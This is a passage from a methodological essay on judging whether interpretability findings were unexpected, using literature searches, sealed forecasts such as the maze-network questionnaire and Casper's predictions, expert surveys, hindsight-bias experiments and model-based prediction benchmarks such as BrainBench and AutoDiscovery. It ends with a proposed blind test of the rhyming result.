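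Lindsey and colleagues also discuss three earlier studies of language models in their own related-work section. Their descriptions match *Future Lens*, Pochinkov and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues. Two of these are also on the other list, and the overlap gives a rough idea of how much both lists missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If one list has $n_1$ items, the other has $n_2$ and they share $m$, the estimated total is

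$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{3 \times 3}{2} = 4.5 .$$

The estimate is probably too optimistic. It implies that the two lists, which contain four different studies between them, missed very little. But the method assumes that the lists were compiled independently, and Maar and colleagues had read the Haiku paper and may have taken references from it. Both lists also consist of research papers, so the estimate doesn't cover forum posts. The most specific earlier statement of the rhyming result was in a forum post that neither list includes.

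### Earlier work on default refusal

In its announcement, Anthropic called Haiku's default refusal counter-intuitive but also directed readers to related findings in a recent paper, which Ferrando and colleagues had posted in November 2024. They used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, such as familiar and unfamiliar athletes. By changing the activity of these features, they could make a model refuse questions it would normally answer, or invent answers to questions it would normally refuse.

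At a coarse grain, the finding is that an internal sense of familiarity helps determine whether the model answers, and Ferrando and colleagues had already stated that mechanism. At a middle grain, the finding is that the model declines by default and familiarity switches this off. Ferrando and colleagues' results fit this account, but they fit the reverse equally well, in which a model answers by default and an unfamiliar name triggers a refusal, because activating features for unknown names should produce more refusals in both cases. At a fine grain, Lindsey and colleagues traced direct connections from features that are active on any conversation with the assistant to features for being unable to answer. They say their work confirms the earlier findings and adds the circuit behind them, a more modest claim than the announcement's.

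The cutoff date matters more here than for the rhymes, because the earlier paper appeared after Anthropic released Haiku and before it published its findings. The team may have seen the paper before studying hallucinations, or found the same features independently and read it later. Only dated notes from the project could show which happened.

The earlier paper also complicates the argument about methods. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, so their earlier result reduces the Haiku team's credit but not necessarily the tool's. However, they chose the concept first, then sorted entities into known and unknown and looked for features that separated the two. This is closer to guessing a concept and probing for it than to searching without a hypothesis.

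### What a search can miss or overstate

A large forum contains a prediction of almost anything. Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts about language models, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of including some remark that models plan ahead, whatever the truth is. The chance of finding at least one such remark is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^{10000} ,$$

or about 99%. Finding one therefore says almost nothing about what the field expected. Now suppose the post also has to match three specific details, each of which a guesser would get right one time in ten. The chance that any post does so by luck falls to about 0.5%. (These numbers are invented.) A specific hit is much better evidence of real insight than a vague one, even if the vague one is more famous.

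The writer's confidence also matters. "Models must be choosing the rhyme first" is a prediction, whereas "perhaps models choose the rhyme first" only shows that someone had thought of it. Searching for the opposite claim helps show how common each view was. If a search turned up three posts that predicted planning and nine that predicted improvisation, people had considered planning but most expected improvisation, and quoting only the three would make the result look expected. *Anticipation in LLMs* contains sentences supporting both views, so a careless searcher could quote it for either.

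Dates can also mislead, because people can edit forum posts after a result comes out and researchers often revise papers after first posting them. The searcher should save the version that existed before the cutoff, using an archived copy where possible, and check that it contains the relevant sentence. The comments by the reader who found the Haiku team's expectation shocking and the later argument about "an astronomer" don't count as prior art, however sensible they are, because they appeared after the announcement.

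Researchers at a company may discuss an idea for months in internal messages that never become public. A public search can therefore show that an idea existed by a certain date, but it can't show that no laboratory had it earlier. The line thanking Jermyn is unusual because it gives a hint of what someone at the company may have read.

Specialists may have written nothing about a question because they never cared about it, not because they expected a different answer. Few interpretability researchers had studied verse before 2025, which probably explains the lack of earlier results on rhymes better than any belief that models improvise. Under patent law, the failure of others is evidence that an invention wasn't obvious only if others had tried to make it. A searcher should likewise look for signs of effort, such as abandoned experiments or negative results, before treating an empty search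 as evidence that a finding was surprising.

Automated checks for earlier work have a poor record so far. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for earlier sources of the ideas in 50 research documents written by AI systems. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work without acknowledging it, and Gupta and Pruthi asked the original authors to verify these cases. Automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate for catching borrowed ideas. Beel and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that proposes and runs its own experiments. Its novelty check classed established ideas as new, including a well-known way of splitting training data into small batches.

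These studies tested proposals for new research, not claims about mechanisms inside a model, and newer systems may do better. But the errors they found would also make an interpretability finding look more original than it was. Language models are still useful for suggesting alternative vocabularies and collecting candidate passages, because a person can quickly reject bad suggestions. A model's failure to find earlier work should carry little weight unless the model can find earlier statements that the searcher already knows about. For the rhyming result, one test would be whether the model finds the post about the angry turtle without being given the word "anticipation".

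## Predictions written down before the result

Searching earlier papers and forums works only if somebody wrote about the right question. A more direct method is to ask people what they expect and keep their answers until the result is known. An answer is a sealed prediction if anyone can later prove its contents and date.

Interpretability researchers seldom collect written predictions before they know a result. In an early and unusually detailed example from 2023, Alex Turner and a small team collected them for a study of a network that steers a mouse through mazes.

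### The maze network and its questionnaire

Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the mouse reached a piece of cheese. The network receives a small picture of the whole maze from above and chooses the mouse's next step. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and in training the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. Turner's team wanted to know what the network would do when the cheese could be anywhere. The mouse might go to the cheese or to the top-right corner, where the cheese used to be. In many mazes it has to choose between them at a particular junction, which the team called the decision square.

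The result could count for or against Turner's shard theory. According to that theory, a trained agent tends to acquire several goals that become active in different circumstances, instead of one overall goal.

Each member of the team recorded predictions individually during the first phase of the work. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, wrote that they did this "to reduce self-delusion from hindsight bias" and to notice when a result really had surprised them. After that phase, but before publishing any results, he posted a questionnaire for other people to make predictions too. He gave facts about the training, asked a few open questions, such as how the trained algorithm might work, and then asked for more than forty percentages, many of them about what the team would find inside the network.

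TurnTrout also asked readers not to treat the coming write-up as a clue about the results. Researchers publish successes more often than failures, so a coming write-up lets readers guess that something worked. To weaken this clue, he promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive.

### What the forecasters expected

Four people posted predictions under the questionnaire. Three (A, B and C below) filled in the form, and the fourth wrote a free-form analysis with some percentages. The table gives some of the answers from the form.

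| Statement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network has a single goal that it plans for | 10% | 0.5% | 10% |
| It has several goals that depend on context | 40% | No figure | 20% |
| It has "something else weirder" than either | 50% | 99% | 70% |
| A probe halfway through the network can locate the cheese with over 70% accuracy | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Something that steers the mouse is stored in an obviously interpretable way | 65% | 99% or 15%, depending on the meaning | 90% |
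| Editing at most 0.01% of activations can easily send the mouse to a range of places in most mazes | 15% | 35% | 40% |

A had chatted with the team about its results and, to A's credit, disclosed this. A tried to give the predictions A would have made without hearing the results, but Fischhoff's students did badly at the same task when he asked them to ignore a reported outcome. A's answers are therefore weaker evidence than those of someone who had heard nothing.

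B refused to give a percentage chance that the team would conclude the network combined a cheese-seeking policy with a corner-seeking one, and wrote "conclude what you want" instead. The objection was fair because the question was about the team's verdict, which a forecaster who knew that Turner favoured shard theory could have predicted without knowing anything about the network.

### What the team found

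Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) reported the first results that March in a forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later published a paper with the same title. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, three distances in the maze were enough to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

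Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals that depend on context. If we accept this conclusion, the result had a surprisal of 1.3 bits for A and 2.3 bits for C. Both had thought "something else weirder" was more likely. But the boundary between the two options is unclear. In some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner, and Turner and colleagues wrote that its goals were richer than those two destinations. Someone less attached to shard theory might have counted that as "something else weirder".

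The team admitted to a mistake that delayed the discovery. Its members had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, so for a while they dismissed the mazes that fitted neither as exceptions.

To find out how the network represented the cheese, Mini and colleagues examined the activity about halfway through the network, which consists of 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each 16 by 16. In eleven channels, high values marked the cheese's position and moved when it did. The team tested what these channels do by replacing their values with values from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's moves mainly, though not entirely, through the cheese's position.

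The researchers had set out to record their expectations, but they have no forecast from Turner for their best-known experiment. They changed one value in channel 55, about 0.003% of the values at that layer, to +5.5, and the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. Turner had a hunch that this would work, but "in a fit of passion" he tried it before recording a prediction.

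The questionnaire contains outsiders' forecasts that bear on this discovery, and they show how much the surprisal depends on how specifically the discovery is described. The fifth statement in the table came with an example, an activation that represents where the mouse is trying to go and redirects the mouse when changed. Forecaster A gave this statement 65%, so its surprisal was only 0.6 bits. The sixth statement describes nearly the same discovery but requires the steering to be easy and to work for a range of places in at least 75% of mazes. Forecaster A gave it 15%. The surprisal was 2.7 bits if the statement counts as true and 0.2 bits if it counts as false.

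It is hard to say whether the prediction came true, because the questionnaire had not defined "easily" or "a range", and nobody had agreed on how many mazes to test. Steering worked reliably towards the upper right and less well elsewhere. A team member estimated off the cuff that edits to about eleven values succeeded around half the time towards the top left and 14% of the time towards the bottom right. The fourth forecaster had given a 75% chance that the team would be unable to steer the mouse to those two corners in very large mazes, with a 33% success rate as the threshold. By the team member's estimate, that forecast was wrong about the top left corner but correct about the bottom right.

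First impressions can also lead researchers to judge a forecast wrongly. Turner and colleagues thought from a few examples that larger mazes might be easier to steer in, but when Mini and colleagues measured this, steering worked less well as mazes grew.

### A surprise that disappeared

C also gave a 90% probability that the mouse would be more likely to take cheese closer to the top-right corner in a straight line, 73% that the number of steps from the decision square would matter, and 70% that the straight-line distance from the decision square would matter. These are the three distances in the paper's analysis, and none of the three results had a surprisal above about half a bit, so a well-informed outsider could have anticipated all of them.

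The third of these mattered most to Turner. A conventional view of reinforcement learning suggests that the network's decisions should depend on the mouse's walking distance to the cheese, not the straight-line distance. Turner had proposed testing for a separate effect of straight-line distance before the project began, and the team reported finding it. A had independently written that straight-line distance would matter and walking distance wouldn't, and was right only about the first. The straight-line effect was less consistent than the other two when the team analysed a second set of mazes.

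A fourth factor did seem to surprise the team. They had expected the mouse to be more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was near the top-right corner, because the network had earned its rewards there. The first analysis indicated the opposite. Turner and colleagues said they were confused and suspected a statistical problem, and further analysis supported this. C had given the team's expected direction only a 35% chance, so C would have scored well on an effect that probably doesn't exist. Forecasts should be scored after the result has been checked, especially when the result contradicts them.

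A reader of the questionnaire asked whether the team was also recording predictions of the form "if my assumption holds, I expect this". The reader pointed out that without them, someone whose prediction fails has a lot of freedom to explain the error away and keep the assumption. For the fourth factor, the team could have written down what it would conclude about shard theory if the effect went the other way.

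### The missing retrospective and the forecasts about language models

TurnTrout had promised to publish the team's answers in a retrospective, and the March post repeated that a review of the team's predictions would follow, but none seems to have appeared. The predictions are therefore public only where a later post mentions them, so readers cannot calculate how often team members were right.

The predictions that did come out include both misses and hits. Turner described two in a follow-up post. In the earlier work, the team had recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze and taken the difference, which they called the "cheese vector". When they subtracted it while the network ran, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Turner then tried to make a similar vector to attract the mouse to the top-right corner. He gave his first idea a 30% chance of working, and it worked.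 He also gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would work on at least 7 of 14 related networks that he had deliberately avoided studying. It worked on nearly all of them, though one was a trivial case because that network ignored the cheese anyway. These forecasts show that he expected the second result and was mildly surprised by the first, but two are too few to show whether he was well calibrated.

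Turner also recorded how likely he thought it was that this kind of vector could quickly change a language model's values without further training. His estimate started at 60%, fell to 35% on 4 March after several other vectors had failed in the maze, and rose to 65% on 9 March after more results and some reading. Success would have had a surprisal of 1.5 bits for him on 4 March and 0.6 bits on 9 March.

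In 2024, after Anthropic released a demonstration in which an altered Claude kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, Turner returned to the March post to claim credit. He called himself "extremely prescient" and recalled giving 60% to the technique being a big deal for language models. His written forecast was only that the technique could quickly change a model's values, and the post left open whether it would work well or reliably. He had still seen the possibility early, and readers can check his claim against the original wording instead of relying on anyone's memory.

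Turner ended the follow-up post with a second set of questions, this time about steering language models. The team had already done a preliminary study of GPT-2 and would resolve each question by its own qualitative judgment. Martin Randall turned the questions into public prediction markets. In May 2023, the team published its results for GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the answers can be worked out from them:

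- Steering worked for at least one vector. Adding the difference between the model's activity on "Love" and on "Hate" made its replies more loving.
- Edits could sometimes be combined, though the team had tested this only briefly.
- Steering did not always damage the model. A vector for weddings made text about weddings more probable and left the model's predictions of other text almost unchanged.
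- The team failed to find a vector for speaking French after about an hour of trying.
- A vector related to accepting death seemed to work, and none for telling the truth appeared among the examples.

The results did not settle whether steering works better in larger models. The failure with French is informative because the questionnaire listed it beside "love" without hinting which would succeed. Anyone who gave both a high probability of success would have been wrong about French.

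### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper posted ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might accomplish, and gave each a probability. The paper came out later that month. By his own assessment, it accomplished only the first three, which were also the only ones he had thought more likely than not.

He then used the forecasts to score the paper. For each accomplishment with a forecast probability of $p$, the paper gained $1-p$ points if it succeeded and lost $p$ points if it didn't. Something Casper had thought 90% likely would earn 0.1 points, and something he had thought 10% likely would earn 0.9. If the forecasts are calibrated, the expected score for each item is

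$$p(1-p) + (1-p)(-p) = 0 ,$$

so a positive total means that the paper did more than the forecaster expected and a negative one means that it did less. Casper's total was −0.74.

The total has a simpler form. Each success adds one point, and every item subtracts its probability whatever happens, so a paper with $k$ successes scores

$$k - \sum_i p_i .$$

Casper counted three successes and the score was −0.74, so his ten probabilities must have added up to 3.74, the number of accomplishments he expected. The score could not have been zero, because the number of successes is a whole number. The possible scores closest to zero were −0.74, for three successes, and 0.26, for four, so the paper fell short of his expectation by less than one accomplishment.

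Each verdict therefore matters. Casper counted the paper's experiments with safety-relevant features as a proof of concept for a useful type of task, his third item, but not as finding and removing a harmful behaviour competitively, his sixth. If a more generous judge had accepted the sixth, the score would have been positive, and the paper would have beaten Casper's expectations.

The paper's score also doesn't measure how accurate Casper's forecasts were. He predicted the outcomes very well, but the paper lost points overall because seven small deductions outweighed three small gains. The score reasonably summarizes his complaint that Anthropic had relied on selected examples and hadn't shown that its method beat simpler methods.

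The paper's score on Casper's ten items is very little evidence of whether any feature was unforeseen, because the items all concerned what the researchers would manage to do rather than what the model would turn out to contain. If the dictionary had revealed a feature that no specialist had imagined, the score would have changed only if that feature also helped with one of the listed tasks. A paper could also score highly by beating strong competing methods with features that everybody expected. To measure surprise about the model, Casper would have had to ask about the features themselves.

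### Sealed files and decision rules

Practice had become somewhat stricter by 2026. One group of researchers committed its two predictions to a public repository before training, and both failed. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a report that states its predictions and the rule for deciding whether they were correct.

A repository is an online store of files that keeps every earlier version. Saving a file creates a fingerprint calculated from its contents, and changing even one word produces a different fingerprint. The person saving the file can set the date by hand, so good evidence of the date comes from somebody else, such as the company that hosts the repository or an independent archive. Researchers who don't want to reveal their predictions early can publish only the fingerprint and release the text later.

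A failed prediction in such a file is much better evidence of surprise than the Haiku team's later statements about rhyme. But a sealed file proves only that somebody wrote the prediction, not that they believed it. A team that wants to look surprised could seal a prediction it expects to fail, so it helps to have outside forecasters with no interest in the result make predictions too. The team could also seal twenty predictions in private and release only the two that failed, which a public list of every prediction helps prevent.

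Without a decision rule, "We can easily steer the mouse to a range of places" could be judged true or false depending on who decides. A better version would say that the team will change one value in channel 55, try 20 random targets in each of 200 mazes, and count the prediction as correct if the mouse reaches the target at least half the time. Even someone who dislikes the outcome could apply that rule. However, a team can write such a rule only after it knows about channel 55, and by then it may already have made the surprising discovery.

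### Forecasts in economics and software development

Social scientists have gone further in making forecasts routine. In 2019, the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt argued in the journal *Science* that researchers should regularly collect predictions before releasing their results. Among other reasons, they said that forecasts show how far a result departs from what experts believed, which makes it harder to dismiss later as obvious. Forecasts also make null results more interesting, because finding no effect is news if experts had predicted a large one. They helped set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers describe a study and other people forecast its results.

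DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how well 15 incentives would motivate people to do a tedious typing task. The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. A claim that experts didn't expect a result should therefore be checked against the group's average forecast as well as a few people's guesses.

Forecasts can also reveal a genuine surprise, as in a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers were doing on software projects they knew well. It collected forecasts of how the tools would change the time each task took.

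| Who estimated the effect | Change in time with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, before the result | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, before the result | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the tasks | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The economists' average forecast was off by 58 percentage points and had the wrong sign. Without the forecasts, a reader could easily have explained the slowdown by saying that experts who know their own code well don't need much help. The result is weak evidence about tools newer than those of early 2025, but the forecasts are an excellent record of what people believed at the time.

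Safety researchers have also occasionally surveyed experts, as they did about emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave more widely.

The METR forecasters were predicting a single number on a scale from much faster to much slower, which included a slowdown even if one seemed unlikely. Interpretability forecasters usually lack this advantage. Nobody can arrange all the mechanisms a network might use on such a scale, so whoever writes the question has to choose which ones to mention.

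### What a closed question can't detect

A closed question names a possible result and asks the forecaster how likely it is. The answer can show that the forecaster thought the result unlikely, but it cannot show that they had not thought of it before, because the question itself brings the result to mind.

The maze questionnaire asked whether there might be an activation that marks where the mouse is trying to go, so that changing it redirects the mouse. A gave 65% and C gave 90%. The team wrote the questions after finishing its first phase, and this one describes the later result with channel 55 almost exactly. The high percentages therefore show that the idea seemed plausible once somebody had suggested it, but not that A or C would have suggested it themselves.

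In answer to the open question, forecaster A guessed that the network divides the maze into patches and repeatedly merges them, keeping track of which points connect. B guessed that something like a signal spreads out from both the cheese and the mouse. C thought the mouse takes a direct route to the top-right corner and then wanders about. None of them proposed a handful of channels that mark the cheese's position. A mentioned a possible "cheese channel" only later, in answer to the closed question about editing the network. The fourth forecaster expected the network to store the cheese's location, though they too may have read the closed question about probes first.

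So the same forecasters might count as having expected the finding or as never having thought of it, depending on which of their answers one reads. The open answers are more relevant to a method that searches without a hypothesis, because a researcher who has to guess isn't given a list of options that includes the answer.

Three forecasters not mentioning an idea is still weak evidence that it was unanticipated. If a share $q$ of similar people would mention an idea unprompted, the chance that none of $n$ people does is $(1-q)^n$. With three people, this chance stays above 5% as long as $q$ is below about 63%. So even if more than half of such people would mention the channels, A, B and C could plausibly all have left them out. With 60 people, the limit would be about 5%. People also rarely write down everything they have considered, so more of them will have thought of an idea than mention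 it.

### Open answers, catch-alls and decoys

The most useful change would be to collect and lock forecasters' answers to the open questions before showing them any closed ones. The maze questionnaire put its open questions first, but all the questions were on one page, so a forecaster could read the closed questions before answering the open ones.

Someone then has to judge which open answers contain the true mechanism. Like the graders of old forum posts, these judges should not know the result. They can use a list of several mechanisms that includes the true one, unmarked, and written rules for how specific an answer must be.

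Two people should sort the answers separately, and a high rate of agreement between them can be misleading. Suppose they agree on 90 answers out of 100, and each says that 10 contain the mechanism. If they had sorted at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on about 82, because most answers would fall under "no" for both. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82} \approx 0.44 .$$

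A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Only a few answers matter here, and the two sorters disagree about many of them, so their rules need improving.

A catch-all option in a closed question lets forecasters say that the list is probably incomplete. In the maze study, the catch-all was "Something else weirder", and everyone who filled in the form gave it at least half of their probability. On its own, this shows only that they didn't trust the other two options. Forecasts from many studies could also show whether specialists overestimate how complete their lists are. Suppose forecasters gave the catch-all an average of 20% in each of 20 studies. If they were well calibrated, the result should fall in the catch-all about four times. If it did so ten times, specialists would be overestimating completeness, which would be a good argument for methods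 that search without a hypothesis. This test works only if someone other than the authors decides what belongs in the catch-all.

Decoys are questions about things the researchers did not find or did not test. They stop forecasters from inferring the result from the choice of questions. After the maze results came out, a member of the team explained that some questions were there "so it wouldn't be obvious what exactly we had found". The team didn't have answers to all of them.

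Decoys also provide a baseline. If forecasters give the true mechanism 65%, that shows real foresight when equally detailed false ones average 15%, but when the false ones average 60%, the forecasters rate most mechanisms as likely and had little idea which was right. This comparison requires decoys that are as specific and plausible as the truth. The maze question about a steering activation included a concrete example in brackets, while most of the neighbouring questions were more general, so an attentive forecaster could have taken the extra detail as a hint.

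## Testing people and models that have not seen the result

Most interpretability findings have no written forecasts, but researchers can still test people who haven't seen the result. They show these judges the true result beside one or more foils (plausible false results) and ask which is true and how confident they are. If most judges choose a foil, people like them probably expected something other than the true result.

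### True findings and their opposites

The easiest foil to make is the true result reversed. Lazarsfeld (1949), in *The American Soldier*, reviewed a large study of US soldiers in the Second World War and listed findings in reverse without telling his readers at first. Grogan-Kaylor reproduces three of them in *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*: better-educated soldiers had more psychoneurotic symptoms, men from the country were usually in better spirits than men from cities, and Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South Sea Islands. Lazarsfeld asked why anyone should spend money on establishing such obvious facts, then revealed that the study had found the opposite of each.

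The trick shows that a false finding can feel obvious, but it doesn't measure how many people believe the finding. Lazarsfeld also chose the findings himself and reversed all of them. *Hindsight Devalues Science*, Yudkowsky's LessWrong post, presented five findings in the same way, and some readers suspected that all five were false. Another reader found that the true result about heat was no difference between the groups, not the opposite of the claim. In *[SEQ RERUN] Hindsight Devalues Science*, a later discussion of the post, a reader suggested tossing a coin to decide whether to reverse each finding.

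In *Research on Teaching*, Wong (1995) tested the effect on 1,215 volunteers in Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area, using 12 findings about classroom teaching. In one condition, volunteers saw a finding beside its opposite, tried to pick the true one and then rated how obvious it was. In another, they rated a single statement, either the finding or its opposite. In the last, they also read an explanation of the statement before rating it. The volunteers couldn't always tell the findings from their opposites, and explanations tended to make a statement seem more obvious. Knowledge of teaching had no consistent effect.

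In *Effects of Accuracy and Plausibility in Predicting Results of Research Findings*, Townsend (1995) showed 220 educational psychology students 16 statements about teaching, half of them false. The students were as likely to predict the false findings as the true ones. Some were experienced teachers, and they did about as well as the others.

An average like this can hide differences between findings. If 90% of judges pick the truth for half of the findings and 10% do for the other half, the average is 50%, the same as if everyone had guessed. A test of one interpretability finding therefore needs many judges for that finding. With two options, a score near 50% means the judges had no shared expectation, and a score well below 50% means most of them expected the foil. If 30 out of 100 judges picked the true result about a language model, the 95% interval would be about 22% to 40%, which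 is good evidence that most such people expected the foil. The Society for the Teaching of Psychology lists five findings that only 14% to 25% of students got right, including that shoppers pay more attention to the number of reviews a product has than to its rating, though whoever chose those findings was probably looking for counterintuitive ones.

The score also depends on which foil the judges see. The invented specialist gave improvisation a probability of 70% and planning 15%. If she had to choose between those two, she would pick improvisation and be wrong. If the foil were instead a mechanism she considered absurd, she would pick planning, and the same finding would look expected. Researchers should therefore use the alternative that people in the field found most plausible, and ask judges for probabilities as well as choices.

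### Predicting neuroscience results

Nearly every interpretability specialist has now heard of the rhyming result, so few are left to test. Researchers could instead test a language model whose training data predates the finding, and they can ask it the same question thousands of times.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested models in this way with the BrainBench benchmark. They took abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023 and changed the results while keeping the background and methods, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or replacing "decreases" with "increases". Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the altered abstracts, and GPT-4 wrote another 100. The judge has to pick the original.

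On the human-written cases, 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time, or 66.2% when counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on each item. The language models averaged 81.4%.

The researchers didn't ask the models which abstract was real. They calculated each abstract's perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. For a text of $t$ tokens, it is

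$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$ after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 8 means an average surprisal of 3 bits per token. Luo and colleagues counted the abstract with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, and the size of the difference as its confidence. Models were more often right when they were more confident, as were the neuroscientists.

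Several checks suggest that the models had not memorised the abstracts. They did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early papers were more likely to have appeared in their training text as drafts. A small model that the researchers trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding the test items, also beat the human experts. Models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were evidently using the background and methods too.

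A high score may not reflect anything like a scientist's expectations. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench. The neuroscientists and the models also mostly found different items hard. The correlation between human and model difficulty was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. Specialists might therefore have easily predicted a finding that a model failed to predict. Asking five models instead of one doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

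### Predicting the results of AI research

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, consider BrainBench too easy because even a tuned seven-billion-parameter model scores above 80%. In their own test, a judge reads descriptions of two research ideas, such as two jailbreaking methods, and predicts which performed better on a set of benchmarks. They collected 1,585 pairs from conference papers. At least one idea in each pair was published after 1 June 2024, which they give as the knowledge cutoff of their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

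Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search papers from before the cutoff, and it chose correctly 77% of the time. Without the extra training it scored about 52%, and they describe such models as no better than random guessing. This description is slightly harsh, because they asked about each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Someone who guessed at random each time would score only 25% under this rule, so the untrained model may have had some relevant knowledge.

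Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language. Five of them judged each of 45 difficult pairs in their field. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, compared with 64.4% for the trained system. The difference is only seven pairs, and the 95% interval for the system's score runs from about 50% to 77%. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system scored 63.6%. Random guessing would score at least that high about 8% of the time.

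*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) covers natural science instead of AI, with 405 questions about physics, biology and chemistry experiments published after March 2025. The 15 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, scored between 14% and 26%, while human experts scored about 20%. Newer models may do better. The scores are much lower than in the other tests partly because many questions did not offer a list of answers to choose from. Models were generally less accurate when they had to write an answer, and less accurate still when the answer was a number.

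| Source | Task | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Pick the real abstract from two | 81.4% | 63.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | Pick the better of two AI research ideas (45 pairs) | 64.4% | 48.9% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Predict an experiment's result, often without options | 14–26% | about 20% |

The experts in the *SciPredict* study were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever they reported. Luo and colleagues found that models were well calibrated, but they inferred confidence from perplexity, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state it. A model's stated confidence may therefore be a poor measure of how surprising a result is.

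Two other papers from 2026 suggest that a model's experience of similar research matters more than its general ability. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained to compare research ideas matched or beat the most capable general models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of AI experiments from nine research settings. Giving models knowledge gained from earlier experiments in a setting raised the correlation between their predicted ranking of new experiments and the true ranking by 0.27. This could help more than switching models or increasing reasoning effort. Even a very capable general model is therefore a poor substitute for a specialist if it has had little exposure to interpretability research.

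### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) used changes in a language model's answers to search for surprising results automatically. The system explores a dataset without a research question. It writes a hypothesis, runs code to test it and uses the result to choose what to test next, favouring lines of enquiry that have already produced surprises.

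To measure surprise, the system asks the model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the yes answers, $k_1$. It then adds the test result to the prompt, asks $n$ more times and counts the yes answers again, $k_2$. It turns the counts into two Beta distributions, which are curves showing how plausible each possible probability of the hypothesis is:

$$\text{before: Beta}(1+k_1,\; 1+n-k_1)$$

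$$\text{after: Beta}(1+k_1+k_2,\; 1+2n-k_1-k_2).$$

The score is the Bayesian surprise, here the distance between these two curves, but it is zero unless the average belief reaches or crosses 50%. Suppose the model answers yes twice out of ten before the test and nine times out of ten after it. The average belief rises from 25% to about 55%, and the score is about 3.5 bits. If the model had answered yes only seven times after the test, the score would have been zero, because the second curve includes the earlier answers and the average would have reached just 45%.

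In a study of more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the discoveries that AutoDiscovery classed as surprising also surprised experts in the field. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how often the other hypotheses surprised experts. The model's score would be almost useless for predicting what surprises people if that rate were 60%, but very good if it were 10%.

AutoDiscovery can find results the model considered unlikely, but not results it had never conceived of, since it has to write down every hypothesis before testing it. It also keeps using the model's original beliefs as results accumulate. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) examined 7,500 of its hypotheses and found that these outdated beliefs make results look new even when earlier ones already implied them. It proposes updating the beliefs after each result. In interpretability, for example,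 finding that a second model plans its rhymes should be less surprising than finding that the first did.

### A blind test of the rhyming result

Nobody seems to have published a blind test of this kind for an interpretability finding. Wen and colleagues compared methods by their benchmark scores and filtered out papers about "understanding", which probably removed most interpretability research. But it would not be difficult to test the rhyming result this way.

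The safest judge is a model whose weights became public before Anthropic released Haiku in October 2024, such as the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released that July. A copy downloaded at the time can't have been trained on anything written later. It may have been trained on the forum post about the angry turtle, but that is fair because specialists could have read the post too.

Researchers would start with a free-response question. They would show the model being tested the line about the carrot, say that another language model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit", and ask for the steps that produced the last word. The question shouldn't mention planning or the line break. They would collect 200 answers in separate conversations, and people who don't know the result would sort the answers by the mechanism they describe.

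In new conversations, the researchers would then show four candidate mechanisms and ask for a probability for each, plus one for "none of these".

| Candidate | How the model reaches the last word |
|---|---|
| Improvisation | It chooses each word as it comes, and near the end of the line it finds one that fits both sound and meaning |
| Planning | Several rhyming words are active at the line break, and one of them influences the words that lead up to it |
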